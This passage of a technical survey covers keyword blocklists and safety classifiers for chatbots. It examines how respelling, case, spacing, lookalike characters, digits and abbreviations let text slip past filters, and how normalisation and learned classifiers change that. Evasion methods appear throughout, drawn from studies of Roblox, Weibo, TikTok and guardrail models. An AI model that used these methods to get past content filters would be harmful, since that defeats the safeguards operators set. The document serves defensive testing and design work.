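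The filter blocked none of 10 harmless prompts. This is weak evidence that it rarely blocks harmless messages, since a filter that wrongly blocks one in ten would still have a 35% chance of passing all ten.

The study's scoring program is a clearer, though unintended, example of a list that fails on ordinary spelling. It counted a reply as a refusal if the reply contained a phrase from a fixed list or was shorter than 50 characters, and as a success otherwise. The list used straight apostrophes (code point 39), but some models' replies used curly ones (code point 8217), so "can't" in the list didn't match "can't" in those replies.

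The program counted 472 successes in 1,750 replies from the seven models, but at least 80 of these were refusals with curly apostrophes. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 49 of those refusals, nearly half of its 102 supposed successes. Its 40.8% success rate made it seem far less safe than the older Llama-3-8B, at 16.8%. When a language model judged the same replies, the rates were 18.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and 17.2% for Llama-3-8B.

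Unicode normalisation and case folding do not treat the two apostrophes as equivalent, but collation with the shifted setting does, because it ignores both. The NISO filing rules also ignore both. Niloy and Rahaman also used the faulty program to score the filter tests, and they call those results provisional.

### How often people respell a term

People who want a program to recognise a term still misspell it. *Digital Medicines Information at National Scale* (2026) reports on about 1.5 million searches in MediVerify, a medicines information service. It measures misspelling by edit distance, the number of characters a person would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another:

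| Edit distance from the stored name | Share of searches |
|---|---|
| 0 | about 85% |
| 1 | about 10% |
| 2 | about 3% |
| 3 or more | about 2% |

An exact filter with the same names on its list would miss about 15% of these searches. The figure is probably lower for everyday terms such as "car park", because some of the missed searches were partial names rather than misspellings, and medicine names are harder to spell.

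Users who see a filter act may deliberately change their spelling. For *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026), Kaushik, Hasan and their colleagues recorded 336 hours of public chat in four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Using software that read the text from the screen, they collected 2,040,839 messages from 105,214 users. Roblox had masked all or part of 88,273 messages, or 4.3%.

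The researchers then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whose messages the filter had repeatedly masked. These users often sent masked words again using different spelling, spacing, abbreviations or digits, or wrote numbers out as words. The researchers didn't report the filter's miss rate or how often it blocked harmless text. Roblox describes its filter as using AI to interpret context, so it isn't a plain word list.

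Odd spellings in this collection may not be deliberate. Kaushik and Hasan note that many players are still learning to write. The software that read the screen could also introduce errors. When checked against messages that people had transcribed, it recovered 92% of them, and the recovered text was on average 97% similar to the original.

Chinese platforms provide older examples. *How We Express Ourselves Freely* (2022) describes how users of Weibo, a microblogging site, adopted variant forms of words because of keyword censorship. Operators can add such forms to their lists. *Tracking and Quantifying Censorship on a Chinese Microblogging Site* (2012) followed a name for China respelled by replacing one character with another that sounds the same. The respelling appeared in about two deleted posts a day over a month, but in 14 on August 22. The researchers concluded that Weibo had searched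 for the new spelling and removed older posts. A filter may therefore miss a respelling only until the operator notices it.

The messaging app WeChat seems to have handled one spelling variation from the start. For *One App, Two Systems* (2016), Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, sent 26,821 keywords taken from other Chinese apps. In private chats in June 2016, WeChat blocked only the name of the Falun Gong religious movement, in both simplified (法轮功) and traditional (法輪功) characters. The middle characters have different code points, as they do in the two Chinese spellings of "car park". The test can't show whether WeChat had two entries or one rule that covered both. In August, WeChat blocked neither spelling.

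WeChat's group chats had combination rules, which blocked a message only if several keywords appeared together. One test message was written as if by a student who was reading a book about democracy movements and whose birthday was June 4, the anniversary of the Tiananmen Square crackdown. WeChat blocked the message but allowed each of its three keywords when sent alone. As with "David Mayer" in ChatGPT, a better comparison rule would not have prevented this. Citizen Lab doesn't estimate how many harmless messages WeChat blocked overall.

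### Spaces and case

None of these studies separately measures how often a keyword filter misses a term because its spacing has changed. Kaushik and Hasan group spacing changes with added letters, missing letters and phonetic spellings, and don't count them separately. Their data may not allow such a count, because they removed messages that were more than 85% similar to another message to avoid duplicates. By one common measure, which divides twice the number of matching characters by the combined length, "car park" and "carpark" are 93% similar. This step could therefore have deleted some of the respellings needed to study spacing.

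Edit distance doesn't separate the variations either. "Carpark" and "car bark" are both one edit away from "car park", but only "carpark" is an ordinary spelling of the term.

None of the studies here tests the effect of letter case separately. Several vendors document that their filters ignore case, but there are no published measurements for vendors that don't document this, such as Amazon and Microsoft.

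Collation may catch only some deliberate changes to a word. *Countering Malicious Content Moderation Evasion in Online Social Networks* (2022) lists five altered forms of "vacuna", the Spanish word for vaccine. One is in capitals with full stops between the letters, and collation at strength 2 with the shifted setting equates it with "vacuna". The other four replace or reorder letters, so they stay different from "vacuna" at every strength. Because these are only five chosen examples, they can't be used to estimate how often collation would catch such changes.

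### Abbreviations

The only measurements for abbreviations are of language models acting as detectors, not of word lists. For *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) wrote 20 sentences of false claims about COVID-19. They altered each sentence in seven ways, including abbreviation, and applied each method at five levels, from about 10% to 50% of the words. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, judged whether each of the 700 resulting texts contained misinformation. In a separate task, the models tried to restore the original words.

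All seven models detected less of the misinformation as the number of abbreviations grew. Five also became significantly worse at restoring the words, but most of the curves the researchers fitted to these results fit poorly, so they don't reliably show when a model can no longer restore the words. Every test sentence was misinformation, so the experiment can't show how often the models would flag harmless text.

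Results may differ for familiar abbreviations, because a model's training data probably contains "St." for "Street" many thousands of times. No study here tests whether a keyword filter that lists "Church Street" matches "Church St."

Some users replace abbreviations with phrases that no filing rule would predict. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) surveyed TikTok users about techniques that included writing "LGBT" as "leg booty". The phrase sounds roughly like the initials but is not their full form. An operator would have to list it separately, which would also block anyone who used it innocently.

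### Numerals

The evidence is much better for digits that replace letters, as in *Se7en*, than for digits that stand for numbers. In *Unvalidated Trust*, Schwarz (2025) put text with digits in place of letters into the comments of harmless code and asked three models to analyse the code. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o each recognised the text in all 100 runs, and none acted on it. In another experiment, with a misspelled word, two models understood the request in all 100 runs and GPT-4o in 99.

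Schwarz argues that respelled terms can pass a literal filter, but didn't test this by running one. The experiments repeated the same material many times, so they show that the models reliably understand those particular strings, but not what share of all respellings they would understand.

Fillies and colleagues found similar results for a wider set of words. When they replaced characters within words, for example with digits, GPT-4o-mini still detected over 80% of the false claims at the highest level of alteration. The researchers attribute this to well-known substitution rules, such as 3 for "e". Results varied more between models when the task was to restore the exact words.

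No study here isolates the difference in how filters handle "7" and "seven", or "1776" and "seventeen seventy-six". The Roblox study reports that users switched from digits to words, but not how often the filter then missed the number.

### A test with harmless terms

The main unknowns are the rules that vendors don't document and the range of spellings that a model recognises. A test could examine both using harmless terms.

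The tester would choose 100 terms for each type of variation and put them on the filter's blocklist. Each term would have a variant that differs in only one way, because "CARPARK" would leave it unclear whether a miss came from the capitals or the missing space. Each would also have a look-alike that the filter ought to pass:

| Type | Listed term | Variant | Look-alike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaces | car park | carpark | carp ark |
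| Case | Turkey | TURKEY | turkey (the bird) |
| Abbreviations | Park Drive | Park Dr. | in the park Dr. Lee fed the ducks |
| Numerals | Platform 9 | Platform Nine | Platform 90 |

The tester would put each string into a short, ordinary sentence and send it to the filter, starting with the listed term itself to check that the list is active. If possible, the filter should report matches without blocking, as Amazon Bedrock can, so that a refusal by the model isn't mistaken for a match. Blocks are often hard to identify from outside. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, found that 12 topics (1.9%) produced no answer. Four returned an explicit error about risky content, and the other eight returned an empty reply, which doesn't show what blocked the answer.

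The tester would then switch the filter off, give the model each sentence in a new conversation, and ask whether it contains the listed term, possibly in another spelling. The sentences should include synonyms such as "parking lot", to check that the model doesn't say yes to any term with the right meaning. Yes-or-no answers don't have to be scored with a phrase list, where the curly apostrophes caused trouble. Several people should answer the same questions, since their judgements may differ from the model's.

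The tester compares the filter's matches with the model's answers to count misses and false matches. The miss rate is the share of strings recognised by the model that the filter fails to match. If the model recognises 96 of 100 spacing variants and the filter matches 60 of those 96, the filter has 36 misses, a rate of 37.5%. The other four variants don't count as misses for the model, though they may for a person who recognises them. The tester should report each type of respelling separately, because a filter that matches every case variant and no abbreviations would have a middling average that describes neither result.

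With 100 terms, the margin of error for each type is at most about 10 percentage points. A fixed matching rule gives the same result each time it receives the same string, so it is better to add terms than to repeat them. The model's answers can vary between runs, so the tester should ask the model each question more than once. The tester should also repeat the whole test on a later date, because operators change their filters, as WeChat apparently did between June and August 2016.

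Look-alikes matter in these tests because almost any rule seems accurate on random harmless text. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) compares five methods for deciding whether two company names belong to the same corporate family. All five had a false-match rate of 0.0% on random pairs of unrelated companies, but on unrelated companies with similar names, the rates ranged from 1.0% for exact comparison to 6.5% for a method based on a language model. Exact comparison presumably made errors because unrelated companies can share a name.

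Testing only look-alikes would exaggerate how often the filter wrongly blocks messages, since few people write "carp ark". The tester should also send ordinary messages and report the rate of wrongful blocking separately for each group. If the filter blocks none of 300 ordinary messages drawn at random from real use, its true rate for such messages is probably below 1%, because a filter with a rate of 1% would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time.

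This design requires control of the blocklist, which outsiders don't have for a filter like WeChat's. They first have to find out which words caused a block. *An Efficient Method to Determine which Combination of Keywords Triggered Automatic Filtering* (Xiong and Knockel, 2019) describes a way to do this with, on average, 10.3% as many test messages as the previous method. Once testers know the keywords, they can vary the spelling one change at a time.

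## Rewriting text to a standard form before matching

A normaliser is a program that rewrites text into a standard form. If the message and the blocklist both pass through the same normaliser, even a filter that compares characters exactly can match "Car-Park" with "car park". An operator who can't find out a vendor's matching rule can therefore control much of what counts as a match by normalising both texts first.

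Each step in a normaliser merges strings by removing a difference between them, so it can cause false matches as well as prevent misses.

### Eight steps

This normaliser first repairs unusual characters, then turns digits and abbreviations into words, and finally removes capitals and punctuation:

| Step | Strings it merges | Information it removes | False match it can cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unicode normalisation (NFKC) | № and No | special forms of characters | 4½ and 41⁄2 |
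| 2. Invisible characters | "Church" with and without a soft hyphen | joiners that some languages need | the Persian for "a letter" and "names" |
| 3. Lookalikes | Cyrillic С and Latin C | the alphabet | Russian "сор" (litter) and English "cop" |
| 4. Digits used as letters | Numb3rs and Numbers | the difference between a code and a word | G4S (a security company) and "gas" |
| 5. Abbreviations | St. and Street | whether the writer abbreviated | "Number 10" in "No 10 people agree" |
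| 6. Numerals | 24 and twenty-four | how the writer wrote the number | "Nineteen Eighty-Four" in "1984 bricks", if read as a year |
| 7. Case folding | Car and car | the difference between names and words | Reading (a town) and "reading" |
| 8. Spaces and punctuation | car-park and car park | sentence boundaries | "car park" in "We left the car. Park rangers found it." |

A soft hyphen is an invisible character that tells software where it may break a word at the end of a line. Removing it is harmless, but some invisible characters affect spelling. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, a Persian word means "a letter" with an invisible non-joiner and "names" without it. The Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelled without the non-joiner.

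Step 4 changes a digit only when it has a letter on each side, so it leaves "24" alone. It turns 3 into "e" and 4 into "a". Some digits can stand for more than one letter. People often use 7 for "t", but in *Se7en* it stands for "v".

Step 8 replaces each punctuation mark with a space and reduces runs of spaces to one. This keeps "we'll" distinct from "well", because it becomes "we ll", but it also keeps "U.S." from matching "US". *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026) describes a similar program, used to score speech recognition, that also deletes everything in brackets. A filter that used this program would miss the listed term "car park" in "the garage (car park) is full".

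None of the steps makes "carpark" match "car park". Deleting every space would, but it would also remove the word boundaries, so the operator lists "carpark" separately.

### One sentence through the sequence

Suppose a user pastes an address from a web page into a message about the television series *Numb3rs*. The page's text has a soft hyphen in "Church", shown below as a raised dot. The user, who also writes in Russian, typed the first letter of "Car" with the Russian keyboard, where С is on the same key as C.

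| After step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | Numb3rs fans met at the Сar-Park, № 24 Chur·ch St. |
| 1. Unicode normalisation | Numb3rs fans met at the Сar-Park, No 24 Chur·ch St. |
| 2. Invisible characters | Numb3rs fans met at the Сar-Park, No 24 Church St. |
| 3. Lookalikes | Numb3rs fans met at the Car-Park, No 24 Church St. |
| 4. Digits used as letters | Numbers fans met at the Car-Park, No 24 Church St. |
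| 5. Abbreviations | Numbers fans met at the Car-Park, Number 24 Church Street |
| 6. Numerals | Numbers fans met at the Car-Park, Number twenty-four Church Street |
| 7. Case folding | numbers fans met at the car-park, number twenty-four church street |
| 8. Spaces and punctuation | numbers fans met at the car park number twenty four church street |

Step 3 makes no visible difference, but it gives the first letter of "Car" the code point for Latin C. An exact search of the last line finds "car park". It also finds "24 Church St." if that entry has been rewritten as "twenty four church street".

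The last line also contains "car park number twenty four". A filter that lists "Car Park No. 24" would match it, although the comma in the original made clear that 24 is the street number.

### Skeletons for lookalike characters

The lookalike step borrows from the Unicode Consortium's security standard, UTS #39, whose "skeleton" test compares strings by appearance. The standard's data file gives many characters a prototype, which is a character or sequence that stands for everything that looks like it. For text written from left to right, the program computes a skeleton in four steps:

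1. Convert the string to NFD, which separates letters from accents.
2. Remove invisible characters.
3. Replace each character with its prototype.
4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The prototype of Cyrillic с is Latin c, and the prototype of œ is "oe". The prototype of m is "rn", because they look alike in many fonts. Lowercase "modem" and "modern" therefore both have the skeleton "rnodern", and the test counts them as confusable. This is useful for checking whether a new username resembles an existing one, but a filter that blocked "modem" this way would also block "modern".

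For right-to-left text, the full test first puts the characters in the order they appear on screen, because two strings can look the same even when software stores their characters in different orders.

The Consortium says the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers". Skeletons can mix several alphabets and are unsuitable for display. Step 3 of the normaliser departs from this advice by passing the replaced letters on to later steps. It limits the harm by using only the mappings between alphabets, which leaves m, 0, 1 and capital I unchanged. The operator should also keep the result as an internal copy for comparison and never show it to a user.

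Skeletons can change when the Unicode Consortium updates the data, so an operator who stores them has to recompute them for each new version. For Unicode 18.0, the Consortium removed many lines from the file. The test had never used those lines because conversion to NFD always replaced their characters first. The Consortium also made corrections based on a large backlog of public suggestions. A filter's matches can therefore change after a software update even if the operator has not edited the list.

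### Why the order matters

Printers in the 18th century often used a long s, ſ, so "Congress" appeared as "Congreſs". The lookalike data maps ſ to "f", which it resembles, while NFKC maps it to "s", the letter it represents. The result depends on which step comes first:

| Order | Result for "Congreſs" | Matches "Congress" |
|---|---|---|
| NFKC, then lookalikes | Congress | yes |
| Lookalikes, then NFKC | Congrefs | no |

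In the second order, NFKC can't correct the mistake because the ſ is gone. *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, by the developer paultendo, reports 30 other conflicts in the Unicode 16.0 data. They involve 16 versions of capital I, which the lookalike data treats as small L, and styled forms of 0 and 1, which it treats as letters. Running NFKC first avoids all 31. paultendo's program uses only 605 of the file's roughly 6,565 entries. These are single characters that resemble a Latin letter or digit, excluding about 800 that NFKC already handles. The program rejects any username that contains one of these 605 characters instead of rewriting the username.

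Deciding when to fold case is harder. In *confusable detection without nfkc*, paultendo describes a project that computes the skeleton before folding case, because folding first would hide some likenesses. For example, it would turn capital I, which looks like small L, into small i, which doesn't. The project also drops the mapping from m to "rn" to reduce false matches.

That order causes a problem if the filter still maps capital I to small L. "ICE RINK" becomes "lCE RlNK" and then "lce rlnk", which doesn't match the listed "ice rink". Folding first merges the two spellings, but then the filter misses "lce rink" with a small L, a plausible mistake by software that reads scanned pages. A filter can catch both by searching two copies of the message, one that is only folded and one that goes through the lookalike step first.

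The normaliser handles abbreviations and numerals before it removes capitals and punctuation, because capitals and punctuation help to interpret them. The capital and full stop in "St." help to identify it as an abbreviation. If the normaliser removed punctuation first, "3.5 metres" would become "3 5 metres", and the numeral step would write "three five metres".

### A second pass should change nothing

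A normaliser is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once. If N(s) is the result for a string s, this means N(N(s)) = N(s) for every s.

Suppose a program folds case before it applies NFKC. The sign № has no lower-case form, so folding leaves it alone, and NFKC then turns it into "No" with a capital N. A second pass gives "no":

| Order | First pass on "№ 24" | Second pass |
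|---|---|---|
| Case folding, then NFKC | No 24 | no 24 |
| NFKC, then case folding | no 24 | no 24 |

Suppose the operator's software normalises the list when the operator uploads it and again when the filter starts, but normalises each message only once. With the first order, the entry "№ 24" becomes "no 24" while the same text in a message becomes "No 24", so the filter misses text identical to the original entry.

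The eight-step normaliser has a similar weakness. If an invisible character stands between an "e" and a separate accent, NFKC can't combine them in step 1. Step 2 removes the invisible character but leaves the "e" and the accent as two code points. Repeating NFKC after step 2 combines them into "é". The skeleton procedure repeats NFD for similar reasons.

The Unicode Consortium used to state that taking the skeleton of a skeleton changes nothing. For Unicode 18.0, it states this only for the four steps listed above. The full test can rearrange right-to-left text, and a second pass could rearrange it again.

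### PRECIS

Internet services face the same problem when they compare usernames. Saint-Andre and Blanchet (2017), in *PRECIS Framework*, set out a standard for preparing and comparing such strings, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force as RFC 8264. It applies its rules in a fixed order:

1. Convert the wide and narrow characters used in East Asian text to their ordinary forms.
2. Make any additional replacements, such as turning unusual spaces into ordinary ones.
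3. Convert capitals to small letters, if the service ignores case.
4. Apply a Unicode normalisation form.
5. Apply any rule for right-to-left text.
6. Check that every remaining character is allowed.

PRECIS converts case before it normalises, so a service that chooses NFKC can have the problem with "№ 24". It recommends NFC instead, which leaves № unchanged, and warns that NFKC can lose significant information. PRECIS also tells programs to repeat the rules until the string stops changing. If the string is still changing after three extra passes, the program should reject it.

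PRECIS generally recommends lower-case conversion over full case folding, because few users or developers understand what folding does. A service that follows this advice treats "Straße" and "STRASSE" as different. This suits usernames, where a false match could connect someone to the wrong account, but it would make a filter miss a keyword written in the other form.

The standard has two classes of string. Identifiers, such as usernames, can't contain spaces, partly because people may consider strings that differ only in spacing, such as "car park" and "carpark", equivalent. Free-form strings, such as passwords and nicknames, may contain spaces and most other characters.

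A chatbot operator can adopt PRECIS's fixed order and repeated passes, but not its rule forbidding any character that it doesn't explicitly allow. A service can ask someone to choose another username, but people expect a chatbot to accept whatever they paste into it. An operator would also need a different response to text that keeps changing with each pass, such as sending it to a person for review.

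Saint-Andre and Blanchet have the server enforce the rules for preparing strings, because a user's device may lack the computing power and can't always be trusted to prepare them correctly. For the same reasons, a filter should normalise messages on the operator's computers even if an app has already done so.

### The list needs the same treatment

A list entry left in its original form may never match. If the filter lowercases messages and removes their hyphens but leaves the entry "Car-Park" unchanged, it misses every spelling, including "Car-Park" itself.

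Normalising the list can also make an entry too broad. "C++" becomes "c" and then matches the last word of "vitamin C". An operator should read the rewritten list before using it. Some entries will have become identical, such as "Car-Park" and "car park", so the operator can delete the duplicates.

Steps that depend on context can prevent a match even when both texts go through them. Suppose the list contains "1776" and the program, lacking context, treats it as a year and rewrites it as "seventeen seventy six". In the message "we ordered 1776 chairs", the program treats the number as a quantity and writes "one thousand seven hundred and seventy six". An exact filter would have matched the original strings, so if the operator wanted to catch the number in any use, rewriting has caused a miss. Searching the original text as well prevents this.

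### How speech software chooses a reading

Programs that read text aloud have to turn "St." and "1776" into words, a task that engineers also call text normalisation. In *A Chat About Boring Problems*, Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023) give the example of "1/4", which could be read as "January the fourth", "April first", "one fourth" or "one slash four".

Commercial systems have mostly relied on handwritten rules, arranged in a network called a weighted finite-state transducer. Each rewriting rule has a weight, and the program chooses the path through the network with the lowest total weight. Engineers can easily correct these rules but find it hard to write ones that account for context. Neural models use context better but sometimes make what researchers call unrecoverable errors, where the original can't be worked out from the output. For example, a model might read "556" as "three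 hundred and fifty six". In a filter, this error could cause a search for 556 to miss the text and a search for 356 to match it wrongly.

Bakhturina, Zhang and Ginsburg (2022), in *Shallow Fusion of Weighted Finite-State Transducer and Language Model for Text Normalization*, compared rules, a neural model, and a combination in which the rules propose readings and a language model chooses one. These are the percentages of sentences each system read correctly:

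| Test sentences | Number | Rules | Neural model | Rules and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for ambiguity | 231 | 68.83 | 55.41 | 94.37 |
| From Wikipedia | 7,551 | 97.29 | 99.07 | 97.79 |
| From audiobooks | 7,677 | 98.65 | 90.40 | 99.01 |

The neural model did best on Wikipedia sentences, but its training data came from the same collection. It did much worse on the other two sets, and in one case read "10001" as "one hundred thousand one". The rules made 72 errors on the 231 ambiguous sentences, while the combination made 13. Ordinary test sets contain few ambiguous cases, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a system handles "St." correctly.

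Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the same 7,551 Wikipedia sentences. After people checked the differences, GPT-4's accuracy was 98.6%, compared with 97.7% for Kestrel, Google's rule-based system. GPT-4 made nine unrecoverable errors and Kestrel made one, reading "9/11" as "nine elevenths".

GPT-4 also paraphrased some text that needed no change, such as replacing "mooted" with "suggested". A listener might not mind, but a filter that lists "mooted" would miss the rewritten text. A filter's normaliser should therefore let a language model choose among readings but not rewrite the whole sentence.

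Later systems rewrite text more accurately. Wong and Alshehri (2025) report in *PolyNorm* that a prompted language model had a lower word error rate than a production system in eight languages. In *EmergentTTS-Eval* (2025), a rule-based program split "$1,890.125375" after the first decimal place and read the remaining digits as a separate number. A language model avoided many, but not all, such mistakes.

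Li and Sproat (2026), in *Last Words*, tested whether models could learn to read numbers in languages they had never seen. They invented six number systems, gave the models a few dozen examples in each, and asked for 500 other numbers below one million. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly, and when it wrote a program for the task, it got almost none of the numbers completely right. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, made no errors in four of the languages. Its apparent errors in the other two came from a bug in the answer key, and Li and Sproat conclude that it performed the task perfectly.

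This largely solves the problem of spelling out a number already known to be a quantity. The experiment did not test whether a model can recognize 1776 as a year in one sentence and a quantity in another.

According to Rime's *pre normalization*, a guide to a commercial speech service, the abbreviations "Dr.", "Mr." and "St." depend on context and may not always come out as expected. The service leaves Roman numerals in English text unchanged.

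*MultiLexNorm++* (2026) examines how language models convert informal spellings to standard words. Their most common error was choosing the wrong word, followed by changing a word that needed no change, and then by leaving an informal spelling as it was. In a filter, an unnecessary change can cause a false match, an unchanged spelling can cause a miss, and a wrong word can cause either.

### Keeping several readings

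The combined system of Bakhturina and colleagues generates several readings before choosing one. For "The train leaves on 1/4", the rules produce "January fourth", "one quarter", "one divided by four" and the unfinished "one/four". Each complete rewriting has a weight of about 1, while "one/four" has a weight of 4 because it still contains a slash. The program drops every version whose weight is more than 0.2 above the lowest, which leaves the first three. A language model then scores each one in the sentence, and "January fourth" scores best.

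Speech recognition has the opposite problem, because "four thirty" could be the time 4:30 or the number in "route 430". *Streaming, fast and accurate on-device Inverse Text Normalization for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes a system that also produces several versions and ranks them with language models.

A speech program must choose one version to say, but a filter can keep them all and report a match if any of them contains the listed term. "Church St." then has two readings, "church street" and "church saint", and the first matches the listed term "Church Street". This does not make "Saint" equal to "Street", since neither word is a reading of the other. Sets of readings can therefore represent the compatibility relation, which no sort key can do.

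They also solve the problem with "1776" on the list. The entry and the message both include the year and the quantity among their readings, so they match each other whichever reading the context suggests.

One problem is that a text can have many versions. "1776 Church St." has six, because the number has three English readings (year, quantity and string of digits) and "St." has two. A message with ten ambiguous expressions, each with two readings, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. The filter can save space by storing only the alternatives for each expression, 20 in total, but the search program then has to follow several possibilities at once, which makes it slower and more complicated than the single pass described earlier.

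Matching against every possible reading also produces false matches. "The church St. Augustine founded" has "church street" among its possible readings, although no reader would choose it. An operator can use a language model to drop unlikely readings, but if the model ranks the right one too low, the filter will again miss the match. Bakhturina and colleagues found that their language model sometimes rendered "Henry III" as "Henry three" and had trouble with years such as 1970. The model was trained on ordinary text, in which people seldom spell out such numbers.

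Keeping more readings also does not help when the rules never produce the right one. The system converted "75F" to "seventy five F" because it had no rule for Fahrenheit.

### The text the model receives

In most of these arrangements, the filter checks a rewritten copy while the chatbot's model receives the original, so the two can interpret the same message differently. If the normaliser turns "Church St." into "church saint", a filter that lists "Church Street" won't match it, but the model may well interpret the address correctly. The filter can also match a phrase that the user didn't write. Once the normaliser removes the full stop and the capital P from "We left the car. Park rangers found it", the filter matches "car park", but the model still receives two separate sentences.

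Saint-Andre and Blanchet warn that different interpretations of the same string can compromise an application's security. A more thorough normaliser doesn't necessarily match the model's interpretation more closely, because each added rule can produce an interpretation that differs from the model's.

An operator could remove the mismatch by sending the model the rewritten text. The model would then receive exactly what the filter checked, but it would lose everything the normaliser removed:

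| User's request | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Is 4½ more than 12? | NFKC writes 41⁄2, or forty-one halves, which is more than 12 |
| Correct the capitals in this letter | case folding has removed them |
| Why does this program confuse `Total` with `total`? | both names are now "total" |
| Translate this Persian sentence | "a letter" may have become "names" |

The operator can't restore the original from the rewritten text. Saint-Andre and Blanchet point out that "stpeter" doesn't show that someone wrote "StPeter". Rewriting a chatbot's reply also loses its original form, and few users would accept an answer without capitals or punctuation. Speech products can deliver rewritten text because the listener hears only the words.

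Rewriting with a language model also takes time. In *Ready to Speak* (2026), a separate rewriting step doubled the time to produce a reply. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by asking for 20 versions of each sentence and taking the most common one, which multiplies the computation further. Replacing characters from a table takes far less computation, so an operator could use a language model only for messages that contain an ambiguous abbreviation or numeral.

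Rewriting many texts may bring only a small benefit. In *Building and Evaluating Fixed-Voice Thai TTS from Synthetic Speech* (2026), a language model rewrote 12.3% of 1,531 difficult test texts before a program read them aloud, and the accuracy of the spoken keywords rose by only 0.3 percentage points. A filter's results could differ, but an operator should measure how many misses a rewriting step removes before running it on every message.

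Some designs pass on only some of the changes they make to the text. *ClawGuard* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security program for AI agents that removes sensitive details from text before passing it on and asks a person about actions that appear disguised.

A chatbot operator could similarly give the model text with only the safest changes, such as NFC normalisation and the removal of soft hyphens, and apply the other steps only to the filter's copy. This preserves capitals, fractions and Persian spelling for the model, but it leaves most of the mismatch in place because the model still has to interpret "St." and "1776" itself.

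## Combining a blocklist with a learned classifier

A learned classifier is a model trained on examples to judge whether a text is harmful, without a fixed word list. It gives each message a score, and the software flags the message if the score exceeds a threshold. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, describe a small classifier for Russian and English. For each message, it produces one number for "unsafe" (u) and one for "safe" (s), which the software converts into a probability:

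P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + e^(s − u))

If u is larger than s, the probability is above 0.5 and the classifier flags the message.

### What a classifier adds and lacks

A classifier can flag a request that contains no listed term. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, tested several filters on 3,196 harmful requests from five published collections. Regular expressions for phrases typical of manipulation matched one of the 3,196 requests. Mamba-130M, a small classifier, flagged 97.5% of them, but it also flagged 42 of the 100 harmless requests in the test, while the regular expressions flagged none.

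Mamba's training data appears to have included other requests from the same collections, which probably helped. When the researchers trained a simpler classifier, LightGBM, without those collections, it flagged only 26% of the harmful requests. A classifier can flag a request that contains no listed term, but it may need to have been trained on similar requests.

Classifiers can also cover more subjects. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) examines sentences that had passed four filters for training data. Of those that the classifier Qwen3Guard then labeled unsafe, 24.0% concerned non-violent illegal acts and 22.8% concerned politically sensitive topics, neither of which the four filters covered.

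A classifier has no rule that an operator can read. It can give "Car Park" and "CAR PARK" different scores, so the operator can only test each spelling, and the result may change with the surrounding text. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), adding retrieved documents to prompts changed the verdict of Llama Guard 4, Meta's safety classifier, in 24% of cases, mostly from right to wrong. A blocklist that matches "car park" still matches it when text is added elsewhere in the message.

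### Why a respelled word can look unfamiliar

Before most language models process text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. If "restaurant" is one token, the misspelling "restuarant" might become "rest", "uar" and "ant". The training data contains the single token many times, but seldom those three pieces in a row.

A misplaced space can have the same effect. *TokSuite* (2025) gives the example of the Turkish phrase "gün sayısı" (day count). After a spacing error, Llama 3.2's tokeniser splits it into "gü", "ns", "ay" and "ısı". A collation that ignores spaces would treat the two versions as equal, but the model receives very different token sequences.

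Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, measured the effect on nine models that turn sentences into lists of numbers representing their meaning. They either removed words at random or replaced characters at random, then checked how well the models still judged the similarity of two sentences. If ε is the share of words or characters affected, the remaining quality is roughly e^(−kε), where a larger k means a faster decline:

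| Change | k | Quality left when ε = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Words removed | 1.41 to 1.57 | 85% to 87% |
| Characters replaced | 5.68 to 8.70 | 42% to 57% |

The comparison exaggerates the difference, because changing 10% of characters affects about 41% of five-letter words. But tokens also matter, since replacing characters altered the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as removing words at the same rate. The models also differed much more from one another when characters were replaced than when words were removed, so an operator can't assume that two classifiers will react alike to a misspelling.

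Large models can partly recover when words are broken into fragments, and *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) cites evidence that their early layers rebuild the words. It also describes two remedies: training a model on several ways of splitting the same text, and using models that work on bytes instead of word pieces. Tao and colleagues found that training on text with errors improved accuracy on such text by up to 19% without reducing it on clean text.

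### Classifiers tested on altered spelling

Three measures are common in tests of classifiers. Recall is the share of harmful texts that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are harmful. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

*Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites 2018 research in which common neural models did much worse on text with spelling errors, and training on such text helped. In a later comparison, GPT-4 handled misspellings almost as well as humans. Many safety classifiers are far smaller than GPT-4, so that result may not apply to them.

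Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, describe a classifier used by Singapore's government. They made five copies of each text in a test set of Singaporean English and added random changes of case, punctuation and spelling:

| Classifier | F1, original text | F1, altered text |
|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 87.1 | 85.6 |
| LionGuard 1 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 64.0 | 52.2 |

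LionGuard 1 scored higher on the altered text, but F1 doesn't show why. The older classifier may have recognised more harmful texts or flagged more texts of every kind.

Oblakov and colleagues report the two kinds of error separately. They took 345 harmful and 450 harmless Russian requests and altered them in eight ways, including these five:

| Version | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests flagged |
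|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.1% | 5.3% |
| All small letters | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| All capitals | 7.0% | 17.3% |
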